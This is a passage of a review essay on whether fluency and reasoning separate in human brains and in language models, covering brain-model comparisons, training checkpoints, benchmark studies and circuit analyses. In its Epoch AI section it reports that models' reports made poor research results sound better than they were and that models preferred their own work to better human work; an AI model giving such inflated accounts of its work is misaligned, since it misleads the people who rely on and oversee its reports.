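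Both sides can therefore agree about adults and still disagree about how people come to think as they do. Riley's argument depends more on how a mind acquires an ability than on what it uses later. A language model starts with no abilities and learns from text, so evidence about learning is more relevant to it than brain scans of educated adults. The evidence about learning suggests that language can teach a learner a good deal about number and other minds.

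Text alone may not be enough to teach these things, since children who learn number words also have fingers to count on and adults who correct them. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data, using versions of the tasks that require no words. They predict that the networks without language would struggle with analogies and with other people's beliefs. Until someone makes that comparison thoroughly, their explanation of why language is such good training material remains a hypothesis.

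### What Fedorenko says about language models

Riley relied heavily on Fedorenko's research, so people sometimes assume that she shares his conclusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, the interviewer asked whether she was saying that everyone has a language model in their brain. "Pretty much," she answered, and said that the language network is "very similar in many ways to early LLMs". Those models, she said, learn the regularities of language and how words relate to each other.

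She compared the language network to *early* models, and only in some ways, so the comparison doesn't imply that later models are limited to what the network does. It also concerns what the network contributes to a person, whose reasoning happens elsewhere in the brain. The phrase "mindless language processor" in the same article is the magazine's, not hers.

Fedorenko also says that the brain's language network handles chunks of "maybe eight to 10 words, max". A modern language model can use information from many thousands of words earlier when it predicts the next token. This lets it connect the start of a long argument to its end, which the language network apparently cannot do, but it doesn't mean that the model can reason.

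She and her co-authors treat reasoning in models as an open question. In a paper she co-wrote, Mahowald and colleagues allowed that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence. In a 2026 paper of which she is the senior author, Kean and colleagues describe language models as having "impressive successes on certain reasoning tasks", while noting that many researchers find their reasoning unreliable on unfamiliar problems. They would not need to consider results on reasoning tests if brain scans had shown that such models can't reason.

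### New proofs

If language models cannot reason, they will fail at problems that require reasoning. In late 2026, AI systems from OpenAI solved several of these problems.

One result was a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that OpenAI released it on 26 October. Physicists had calculated with theories of this kind for decades, but nobody had proved that the mathematics defines a consistent theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The AI proved this for the pure form of the theory, which leaves out matter. A computer checked the proof, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it. The proof solved half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of unsolved questions in mathematics.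 The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle must have some mass, was still open in late November, according to a Yam News report. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues give the committee's view that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

A month later, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) calls them the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming means finding the best value of some quantity within a set of limits. A bakery might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to make from a fixed amount of flour and oven time.

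- Earlier methods with a guarantee of efficiency could need more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The AI found an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are.
- The limits in such a problem mark out a shape with flat faces, and if there is a best answer, one can usually be found at a corner. One popular method walks along the edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short walk always exists between any two corners, in the sense that its length never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. The AI proved that this is false, as the title of Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026) announces, and the proof-checking program Lean confirmed it.

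Nobody had published answers to these problems, so the systems could not have copied them from their training text. Good prose could not have made the Hirsch proof pass, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

Rollofthedice2 offers weaker evidence. In a well-known joke paper, the engineer Doug Zongker replaced all the content words with "chicken". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 concluded from what was left, including the diagrams and numbers, that the original subject was probably image or video compression. This may be a clever inference. But people have discussed the joke online for years, so Claude may have learned the answer from those discussions, a problem the new theorems don't have.

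A defender of Riley's third step could say that the AI only generated huge numbers of attempts while a proof checker threw out the bad ones. A checker helps, but it can't suggest what to try next, and the number of possible proofs grows so fast with their length that random attempts would almost never produce a long correct one. To find one, the AI must have been very good at telling promising steps from hopeless ones, which is much of what we mean by reasoning in mathematics.

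One could also define reasoning as the process that humans use. The proofs would then leave the question open, because two different processes can reach the same theorem. Other definitions make it easy to conclude that a model can think. Newport's *When it Comes to AI* describes an essay by James Somers that starts from the idea that thinking means using a "compressed model of the world" to make predictions. Under that definition, a system that predicts text well is already a good candidate for a thinker. If reasoning instead means reaching conclusions that follow from what is given, including on new problems, then these systems reasoned.

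The results also contradict a claim that Landymore reported alongside Riley's. David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, used a mathematical formula to argue that language models' creativity can never reach professional standards "under current design principles". Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades, so the limit can't apply to creative work in general. It could still hold for Cropley's examples, who were writers, artists and designers, because proving a theorem doesn't show that an AI can write a good novel.

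### What remains of the argument

The proofs refute the claim that language models can't reason. They don't refute Riley's narrower claim that adding more text would never have been enough, because developers also train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. Mahowald and colleagues had already observed that training on more text improved models' grammar much more consistently than their reasoning, and that developers had therefore turned to other kinds of training.

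The essay's argument about scientific revolutions also partly holds up. Riley drew on the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Richard Rorty to argue that new theories come from people who are dissatisfied with the old ones, and he thought an AI has no reason to be dissatisfied with its data. Rollofthedice2 answers that Einstein, too, built on the work of Mach, Maxwell and Lorentz, and that dissatisfaction with a theory comes from noticing where it fails. The new proofs don't settle this dispute, because people had already posed the problems and decided they were important. But Riley's argument doesn't rely on brain scans, so the separation of language and thought doesn't support it.

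Tenenbaum, in *Language Is Not All You Need*, makes a milder claim than Riley's. He writes that there is far more to intelligence than language, since young children and animals learn quickly and robustly without it, while language models succeed and fail unevenly. This is compatible with all the models' results. Language models also need far more text than any person hears or reads in a lifetime, so their results show that a machine can learn to reason with the help of that much text, but not that it can learn as efficiently as a child.

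The claim most clearly connected to language is that some knowledge is never written down. People who communicate efficiently leave out what their readers already know. Hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and this kind of gap may be why the chatbots recommended walking. A model can sometimes fill such a gap by combining facts that people did write down, but for other gaps the text will contain too little information.

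Riley's example is riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the same example to illustrate what he called tacit knowledge. Rollofthedice2 replies that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding involves. People blind from birth learn a surprising amount about how things look from what others tell them, so descriptions can replace some experience, but a person can know what riding involves and still be unable to ride.

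Polanyi described the rule cyclists follow without knowing it. They steer towards the side on which they are falling, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. A learner who reads this will still fall off, because nobody can do the calculation in time, but a computer with the right sensors could do it easily. Knowledge that is tacit in people can therefore be available to a machine if someone has measured it and written it down. Text can't supply information that nobody has recorded, such as how much play there is in the handlebars of a particular old bicycle.

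## Do fluency and reasoning come apart in what models do?

The new proofs show that AI systems trained on text can reason, but not that a model that writes well also reasons well. It was hard to find a clear case of a person who speaks fluently but reasons poorly. Language models are easier to study because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to see when each ability appears.

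### Grammar comes early

OLMo 2 is a family of models from the research institute Allen AI, which publishes their training text and checkpoints. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) followed the seven-billion-parameter version (7B) through training and compared its progress on two tests.

The grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable English. One pair is "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The test covers 67 kinds of contrast in word forms, grammar and meaning.

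The other test is about beliefs. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and his bag in the study, and Seana later moves the keys to the study. Ed sees her do it in only some versions. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and the researchers check whether the model gives a higher probability to "hall" or "study". If Ed didn't see the move, the correct answer is "hall". People get 83% of these false-belief versions right.

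The model scored above 80% on BLiMP, a grammar test, within 25 billion tokens of training. Its overall score on the belief test did not stay above chance until the model had trained on at least 300 billion tokens. Its grammar score then held steady for the rest of training, while its belief score kept fluctuating.

For a long stretch of its training, OLMo 2 handled English grammar well but performed roughly at chance on the questions about Ed. Like the case of the man who can walk but not run, this is a single dissociation, and keeping track of beliefs may simply be harder than grammar. Practice at tracking beliefs is probably also rarer in the training text, since every English sentence is an example of English grammar but few depend on what somebody mistakenly believes. Under either explanation, a reader could not have told from the model's good grammar during that stretch whether it could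 follow the story.

The later success is also weaker than "above chance" suggests. The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining.

| Did Ed see the move? | Unfinished sentence | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "Ed thinks the keys are in the" | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| No | "Ed goes to get the keys from the" | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Yes | "Ed thinks the keys are in the" | 69% | 19% | 35% |
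| Yes | "Ed goes to get the keys from the" | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The 7B model averaged only about 57% over the four rows. The 13B model looks excellent in the top row, but when Ed had watched Seana move the keys, it usually still gave the old place as where he thought they were. Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute this to the word "thinks." English speakers tend to say that Ed *thinks* something when he may be wrong and that he *knows* it when he is right, so a network can learn to complete "Ed thinks" with whatever isn't true. They don't conclude that the models can't track beliefs, because the word affects adults similarly, though less strongly.

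Across 17 models from six families, training on reasoning increased this sensitivity to wording. However, the researchers measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out any steps first, which their training had prepared them to do.

### What brain scans add

Researchers can also study the order of learning by comparing the model with a human brain at each checkpoint. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) calls language models the best available models of the human language network because their internal activity predicts the network's activity when people read or hear the same text.

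Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, used scans of 49 English speakers who had listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. Their method had four steps:

1. They averaged the scans into a single typical listener.
2. They ran the text of the book through OLMo 2 and recorded the network's internal activity.
3. For each voxel, they fitted a weighted sum of the model's activity to the brain signal, using eight of the book's nine parts.
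4. They used those weights to predict the signal during the remaining part, and calculated the correlation between the prediction and the real signal. Each part took a turn as the one left out.

Early language models predicted activity in the two halves of the brain about equally well. This was odd, because aphasia usually follows damage to the left half. OLMo 2 began to predict the left half better than the right fairly suddenly, after about 10 billion tokens of training.

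Scores on BLiMP rose over the same period. The text that the model wrote from openings such as "Once upon" also improved, becoming well formed between 5 and 13 billion tokens, according to another network trained on human judgments of grammar. The model's scores on school mathematics, science questions and commonsense tests did not rise at that point, and it did not get better at telling a correct calculation, such as 36 × 41 = 1476, from one that was slightly off. It had learned to match brackets well before then.

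Many things improve during training, so two curves can rise together by coincidence. The results in other languages make coincidence less likely. OLMo 2 was trained mostly on English text and learned French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier repeated the analysis with French and Chinese listeners, the advantage for the left half of the brain also appeared later and more slowly. They also found the English pattern in two models from another family, Pythia.

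They warn against concluding that only grammar matters to the match. In an earlier experiment by Kauf and colleagues, changing content words weakened the match with the brain more than changing word order did. This fits the distinction between formal and functional competence well enough, because formal competence includes word meanings.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested how well Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters predicted activity in the human language network at 34 checkpoints during training. It identified each model's language units with the same kind of localizer used in brain scans. For the first 128 million tokens, these units predicted the brain activity no better than an untrained model's did. The match then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and levelled off. Scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept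 rising through the rest of the 300 billion tokens, and they were significantly less closely related to the match than grammar scores were.

Early in training, the words that a model predicted poorly were the ones that people read slowly. This relationship weakened once the models became better than people at predicting text.

These findings count against the inference from dissociation, because the Pythia models kept getting better at science and commonsense questions after they had stopped becoming more like the language network. But the evidence is suggestive at best. The match score is a crude measure, and even an untrained model reaches about half the score of a trained one. AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the models mainly with the language network, and suggest that future work check whether models come to resemble the multiple demand or theory-of-mind networks as they learn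 to reason.

A correlation between a model's activity and the brain's could be a side effect of something else, so Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested the effect of reducing it. They trained three small models to predict brain activity badly while staying about as good at predicting words. They gave control copies the same training with the brain images in the wrong order. The models trained to predict brain activity badly did worse than the controls on a collection of more than 200 language tests, especially those of grammar and meaning, although the results for one of the three, GPT-2, were less consistent. This suggests that models use whatever makes their activity resemble the brain's for language.

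However, a model's match with brain scans depends on the language it was trained on, so it doesn't measure the model's general quality. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared two models of the same size and design. LLaMA-2, trained mostly on English, reached 85% of the highest score that the noise in the scans allowed for English listeners but only 50% for Chinese listeners. Baichuan2, trained mostly on Chinese, reached 85% for Chinese listeners and 59% for English listeners. These scores provide little evidence about whether either model can reason.

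### From "patchy" to uneven

The pattern seen during OLMo 2's training had already appeared across generations of language models. Mahowald and colleagues show how successive systems completed the words "The meaning of life is". A network from 2011 produced ungrammatical nonsense. GPT-2, from 2019, produced grammatical sentences that were hard to make sense of, ending with the claim that "people are just machines". GPT-3 and GPT-4 produced text that was both grammatical and sensible. Models had therefore more or less mastered English sentences by 2019, when their reasoning was still poor.

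The verdict of 2023 and 2024, that models were near human level in form but patchy in function, was fair for the systems of that time, but the part about function is now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games. Grammar no longer distinguishes the leading models, and some reasoning tests leave almost no room for improvement.

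Other abilities lag behind. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for the same model. Scores on different tests are not on a common scale, so this doesn't mean the model is 25 points worse at using computers than at mathematics. But it makes almost no mistakes on some very hard problems and still fails at many office tasks.

The evidence is less settled for reasoning about other people. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on three theory-of-mind tests. The reasoning models scored higher on one test, lower in every pairing on another, and lower in most comparisons on the third. Training on mathematics and programming evidently doesn't guarantee a better grasp of what other people believe.

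A second paper, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), reaches the more favourable conclusion stated in its title. Both papers could be right, since writing out the steps might make a model's answers depend less on the wording of a question without making them more accurate on average. The second paper also notes that users can't switch off the reasoning in some models, so there is no way to measure how much it contributes to their scores.

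### Right definitions, wrong examples

Readers often judge a model by its explanations. If a chatbot can explain clearly what a haiku is, they may assume that it can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why this assumption works for people and whether it works for models.

They argue that a short exam can test a whole subject because people misunderstand things in a small number of systematic ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, and a question or two will expose it.

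They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and they call the correct interpretation *f*\*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that only *f*\*, of all the interpretations a human might have, gets entirely right. A human who passes the keystone therefore understands the concept. A model might have an interpretation that no human would have, so it could pass the keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

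To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether the models could use the concepts that they had defined correctly:

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept (guessing gives 50%) | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
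| Edit an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes several fair criticisms. The paper had no human comparison group, and plenty of students can recite a definition that they can't apply. Its examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, which is a strange source for material with right and wrong answers. The post also objects that the paper doubled its error rates to make them look worse. The paper did double the first row, to 0.55, so that 1 would mean guessing. But the post halves all three rows to undo this, and the paper says that it rescaled only tasks on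 which guessing would score 50%.

The lack of a human comparison group matters most. Applying a concept is usually harder than defining it, so people would show some gap too. The claim that models make mistakes no human would make depends on how large that gap is. Mancoridis and colleagues offer only examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make. Some, including the rhyme, are persuasive, but they can't show how often people would fail.

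Another of their experiments tested whether each model agreed with itself, so it doesn't need a comparison with people. The model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 means the model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.04, compared with 0.13 for its ordinary model V3.

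Models trained to reason contradicted themselves much less, but they were not clearly better at applying definitions. R1 did somewhat better than V3 at judging examples, about the same at producing them and worse at editing them. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no published retest on newer ones. The experiment shows that a model can explain a concept well and still misuse it, but the error rates can't be applied to models from late 2026.

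A correct definition is better evidence of ability than good prose, because producing one requires some knowledge of the subject. But a reader who relied on these models' definitions would still have overestimated them.

### Polished reports on weak research

Recent work by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives clear examples of models writing well about poor results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The models had not seen the human method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their reports made these results sound better than they were.

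Later that month, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a broader test built from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Ordinary benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them, so Epoch AI judged the models by the standards it applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

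Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models the group tested in November met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The failures had little to do with language. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

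That preference makes the other faults harder to correct. If a model can't recognize when another draft is better than its own, it won't learn from that draft as a discerning researcher would, and nothing prompts it to improve on its first attempt. Its confident account of the result will also seem sincere to anyone reading the text.

These tasks come from one organisation, and people who do the same jobs marked them against a high standard. A model can fall short of a good employee and still be very useful. Two Claude models did reach the level of a hired contractor at one task, analysing a data centre. Any explanation of these results must also account for the theorems that OpenAI's systems proved in the same months. One likely explanation for the difference is that a proof checker catches mathematical mistakes at once, but there is no equally quick and reliable check for whether a research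 idea is dull or the main finding is buried on the fourth page.

### Why good models tend to be good at everything

Despite these gaps, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024 that this held across hundreds of models, on tests ranging from reading to mathematics. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people's test scores are related in a similar way, and they developed factor analysis to study it.

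Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce the correlations between tests. The simplest version has one:

z = λg + e

Here *z* is a model's score on a test, measured in standard deviations from the average model, and *g* is the model's hidden general ability. The test's loading, λ, measures how strongly the score depends on *g*. The term *e* is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If the *e* terms of two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings.

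An analyst calculates the loadings from the correlations. Suppose that, across many models, grammar and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.63, grammar and programming 0.56, and mathematics and programming 0.72. The square of the loading for mathematics is then 0.63 × 0.72 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The squared loading is also the share of the variation in mathematics scores that *g* accounts for, which is 81% in this example. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.7 for grammar and 0.8 for programming.

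*g* could reflect differences in model size and training text rather than a part of the model that does the thinking. Being larger and learning from more and better text improves almost everything a model does. For example, OLMo 2 improved at both grammar and school mathematics over its training, so its scores on the two would be correlated across checkpoints, even though for a long time it was good at grammar but not at mathematics.

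One factor isn't always enough to describe language models' test scores. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the scores best, covering reasoning, comprehension, and what they called core language modelling. These factors are statistical groupings of tests, and the analysis doesn't show whether anything inside a model corresponds to them.

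If someone picked a model at random from all those ever built, including the one from 2011, good grammar would be evidence of better reasoning, because the ungrammatical models can't do mathematics at all. But hardly anyone faces that choice. Today's users choose among models that all write well, so they can learn almost nothing from the quality of the English about which one reasons better, even if fluency and reasoning are strongly correlated across the field's history.

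What the correlations do support is an inference from one demanding test to another. A model with an excellent mathematics score is likely to be good at programming too. Epoch AI relies on this when it combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the index down for two leading models:

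| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. Both models are near the top on everything, as one would expect if there were a general factor, but a programmer who chose between them by overall score would choose the wrong one.

The index is least informative for comparing models with similar scores, because those models differ mostly in *e*. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have roughly the same overall score, but they finished 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work.

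## Are language and reasoning separate inside models?

Test scores show that models learn grammar before they learn to reason, but not whether the two abilities use the same parts of the network. Researchers can investigate this directly, because they can read every number a network computes and switch any part of it off and on again. Neuropsychologists can't do this to a person, so they have to study the damage that strokes cause, wherever it occurs.

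Today's chatbots run on transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's information separately. Both add their results to a running list of several thousand numbers for each token, which later layers use. If different parts of the model handle grammar and arithmetic, that separation has to develop during training.

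Researchers have looked for a division between language and reasoning inside models by switching off the parts that respond to language and by tracing the connections used for individual tasks. They have also built models with separate parts to see whether such models work better.

### Switching off the units that respond to language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the localizer that neuroscientists use for the brain's language network to 18 models:

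1. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, and recorded the running list after every layer. They called each position in a layer's list a unit. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.
2. For each unit, they compared the size of its activity for sentences and for nonwords, using a t-statistic. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference.
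3. They took the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics as the model's language units, which is about 1,300 units in the Llama model.
4. In ten of the models, they set the language units to zero and gave the model language tests. Switching off parts of a model in this way is called ablation. For comparison, they also ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen units.

Disabling even just the 0.125% of units most selective for language clearly lowered the models' scores on grammar tests, while disabling as many random units made little difference. The intact models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Most of the example completions were the same after random units were disabled, although one was "jumped over the lazy lamb". With its language units disabled, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The language units also responded less to sums and computer code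 than to sentences, as the brain's language network does.

The same approach worked less well for reasoning. To find units for difficult thinking, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard sums with easy ones. To find units for theory of mind, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about out-of-date photographs or maps. Only three of ten models did worse on difficult mathematics problems when the hard-sum units were ablated than when random units were. Four of ten did worse on questions about false beliefs when the theory-of-mind units were ablated than when random units were.

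These results do not reproduce the dissociation seen in S.A., who lost grammar and could still reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that this dissociation "is not evident in LLMs", because a model without its language units can't understand any problem posed in words. S.A. could look at an array of shapes, but a text-only model receives every puzzle as text. A model that fails after ablation may still have the ability to solve the puzzle but be unable to understand the question.

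### Was the damage specific to language?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that the ablations don't show what the units are for. A unit's value is rarely zero in normal use. Setting it to zero gives later layers combinations of values unlike those in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Some units also have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and rounding these values is enough to break a model. If the localizer picked out such units, ablating them would harm everything the model does.

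The comparison with random units doesn't fully answer this objection, because a random 1% would miss most of the very large units. But the objection is weaker than it looks with this localizer. Multiplying a unit's values by 20 leaves its t-statistic unchanged, because the difference and its uncertainty grow together, so a large unit would be selected only if it also responded reliably to sentences. The experiment lacks a task that the damaged models could still do, which would show that they had lost language in particular.

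The localizers for reasoning did worse in a larger test by a team that included two of the original researchers. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) covered 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers ablated the 1% of units most active according to each localizer, and compared the harm with that from ablating random units and the least active ones. On three tests of false beliefs and three of mathematics, ablating the selected units did not harm performance significantly more than ablating the controls.

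Two further results make it doubtful that the localizers found the right units. On the main mathematics test, ablating the least active units did the most harm. On all three false-belief tests, ablating the units found by the mathematics localizer did more harm than ablating those found by the theory-of-mind localizer. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied material, since their mathematics localizer contained only addition and subtraction. They did not repeat the language localizer, so their results don't bear on the fox experiment.

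### Units for agreement and for other minds

A localizer can also target a single rule of grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the 67 kinds of sentence pair in BLiMP, the grammar test also used to track OLMo 2's progress. For each kind, they looked in seven models for the 1% of units whose activity best distinguished the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

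The localizer gave consistent results. When it was run separately on two halves of the sentences for one rule, the two sets of units it picked shared between 63% and 95% of their members. It was also run on fake pairs made only of grammatical sentences, half of them labelled "ungrammatical". The sets then shared about 1%, as expected by chance, so the localizer was not just picking the same unusually large or erratic units each time.

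Ablating a rule's units lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8% in a DeepSeek model to 20.9% in a Gemma model. Results were similar when Kryvosheieva and colleagues made a less drastic change, replacing each unit's activity with its average instead of zero.

The units for different rules overlapped most when the rules concerned agreement. "The dogs are" requires agreement between subject and verb, "these dogs" between determiner and noun, and "Maria hurt herself" between a pronoun and the person it refers to. Each type shared 15% to 23% of its units with the other two, but only 6% to 8% with rules unrelated to agreement. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more of their units for subject–verb agreement. But no unit was among the selected 1% for all 67 rules, so the models did not have one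 set of units that handled all of grammar.

Social reasoning may overlap with pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means by a remark such as "Water!" In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) examined whether models use the same machinery for pragmatics as for reasoning about other people's beliefs. Brain imaging suggests that people do to some extent.

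They first tested 48 models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Across models, average scores on the two had a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. This is consistent with the two abilities sharing machinery, but separate mechanisms that improve with the same training would also produce a correlation. Grammar scores may be poor predictors only because they differ little among good models.

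Tsvilodub and colleagues then used localizers with 100 new stories per condition instead of ten. This time they found units that mattered for theory of mind, which suggests that the earlier localizers failed partly because they had too few examples. They call their evidence that pragmatics and theory of mind share machinery suggestive. If it holds up, grammar and social understanding would be separate inside these models, and pragmatics would be part of social understanding.

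### Tracing a circuit

Ablation can show that a model needs certain units for a task, but not that those units are enough. A circuit is a small part of a model that can by itself reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers usually describe it as a set of edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to another.

To find a circuit for subject–verb agreement, a researcher needs pairs of inputs that call for opposite answers. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The researcher runs the model on the first sentence, but replaces the signals on some edges with those from the second. If replacing an edge's signal moves the prediction towards "is", that edge matters for the task. This avoids the problem with zeros, because the replacement signals are ones the model really produces.

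A model has far too many edges to test one at a time. Researchers therefore estimate each edge's importance by multiplying the change in its signal between the two sentences by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that signal. They rank the edges, keep the most important ones, and check whether these are enough using a measure called faithfulness:

F = (c − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the model's score is the probability it gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones. The whole model scores *a* on "The keys" and *b* on "The key", and *c* is its score when the circuit carries signals from "The keys" and every other edge carries signals from "The key". If *a* is 0.80, *b* is −0.70 and *c* is 0.59, then F = (0.59 + 0.70) / (0.80 + 0.70) = 0.86, so the circuit recovers 86% of the difference between the whole model's two scores.

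One way to compare the circuits for two tasks is to measure their overlap, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. If an agreement circuit has 100 edges, a circuit for keeping track of objects in boxes has 60, and they share 20, the overlap is 20 / (100 + 60 − 20) = 0.14. Identical circuits would score 1, and two random circuits that each contained 2% of a model's edges would score about 0.01.

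Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs the other task. To test the box circuit on agreement, the researcher lets only the box circuit's edges carry signals from "The keys" and gives every other edge the signals from "The key". If the score is now −0.55, the cross-task faithfulness is (−0.55 + 0.70) / 1.50 = 0.10, which means the box circuit has recovered a tenth of the model's ability to choose the right verb.

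These measures can disagree because some edges matter more than others. Two circuits might share many edges that only pass words along, and still be useless at each other's tasks. Or they might share only a few edges, but those edges might carry most of the information both tasks need.

### Is there one circuit for language?

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested formal competence, such as choosing a verb, choosing "she" after "Maria said that", and pluralising an invented noun. Five others tested functional competence, such as naming the capital of France, tracking which box holds an apple, and giving a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The circuits were small, from 0.7% of a model's edges for verb agreement to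 3% for remembering the colours of objects.

| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit performs which task |

If models had a language network like the brain's, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with those for functional tasks. Instead, the overlap column shows that formal circuits had about as little in common with each other as with the rest. The parts that all the circuits shared were mostly a chain of feed-forward blocks running through the whole model. When Hanna and colleagues removed these shared parts, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

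The results in the last column look more like the brain's separation of language and thought. Formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than they performed functional ones, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The grouping was clearer when they built circuits from individual neurons instead of edges. But a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, and hardly any on a functional one.

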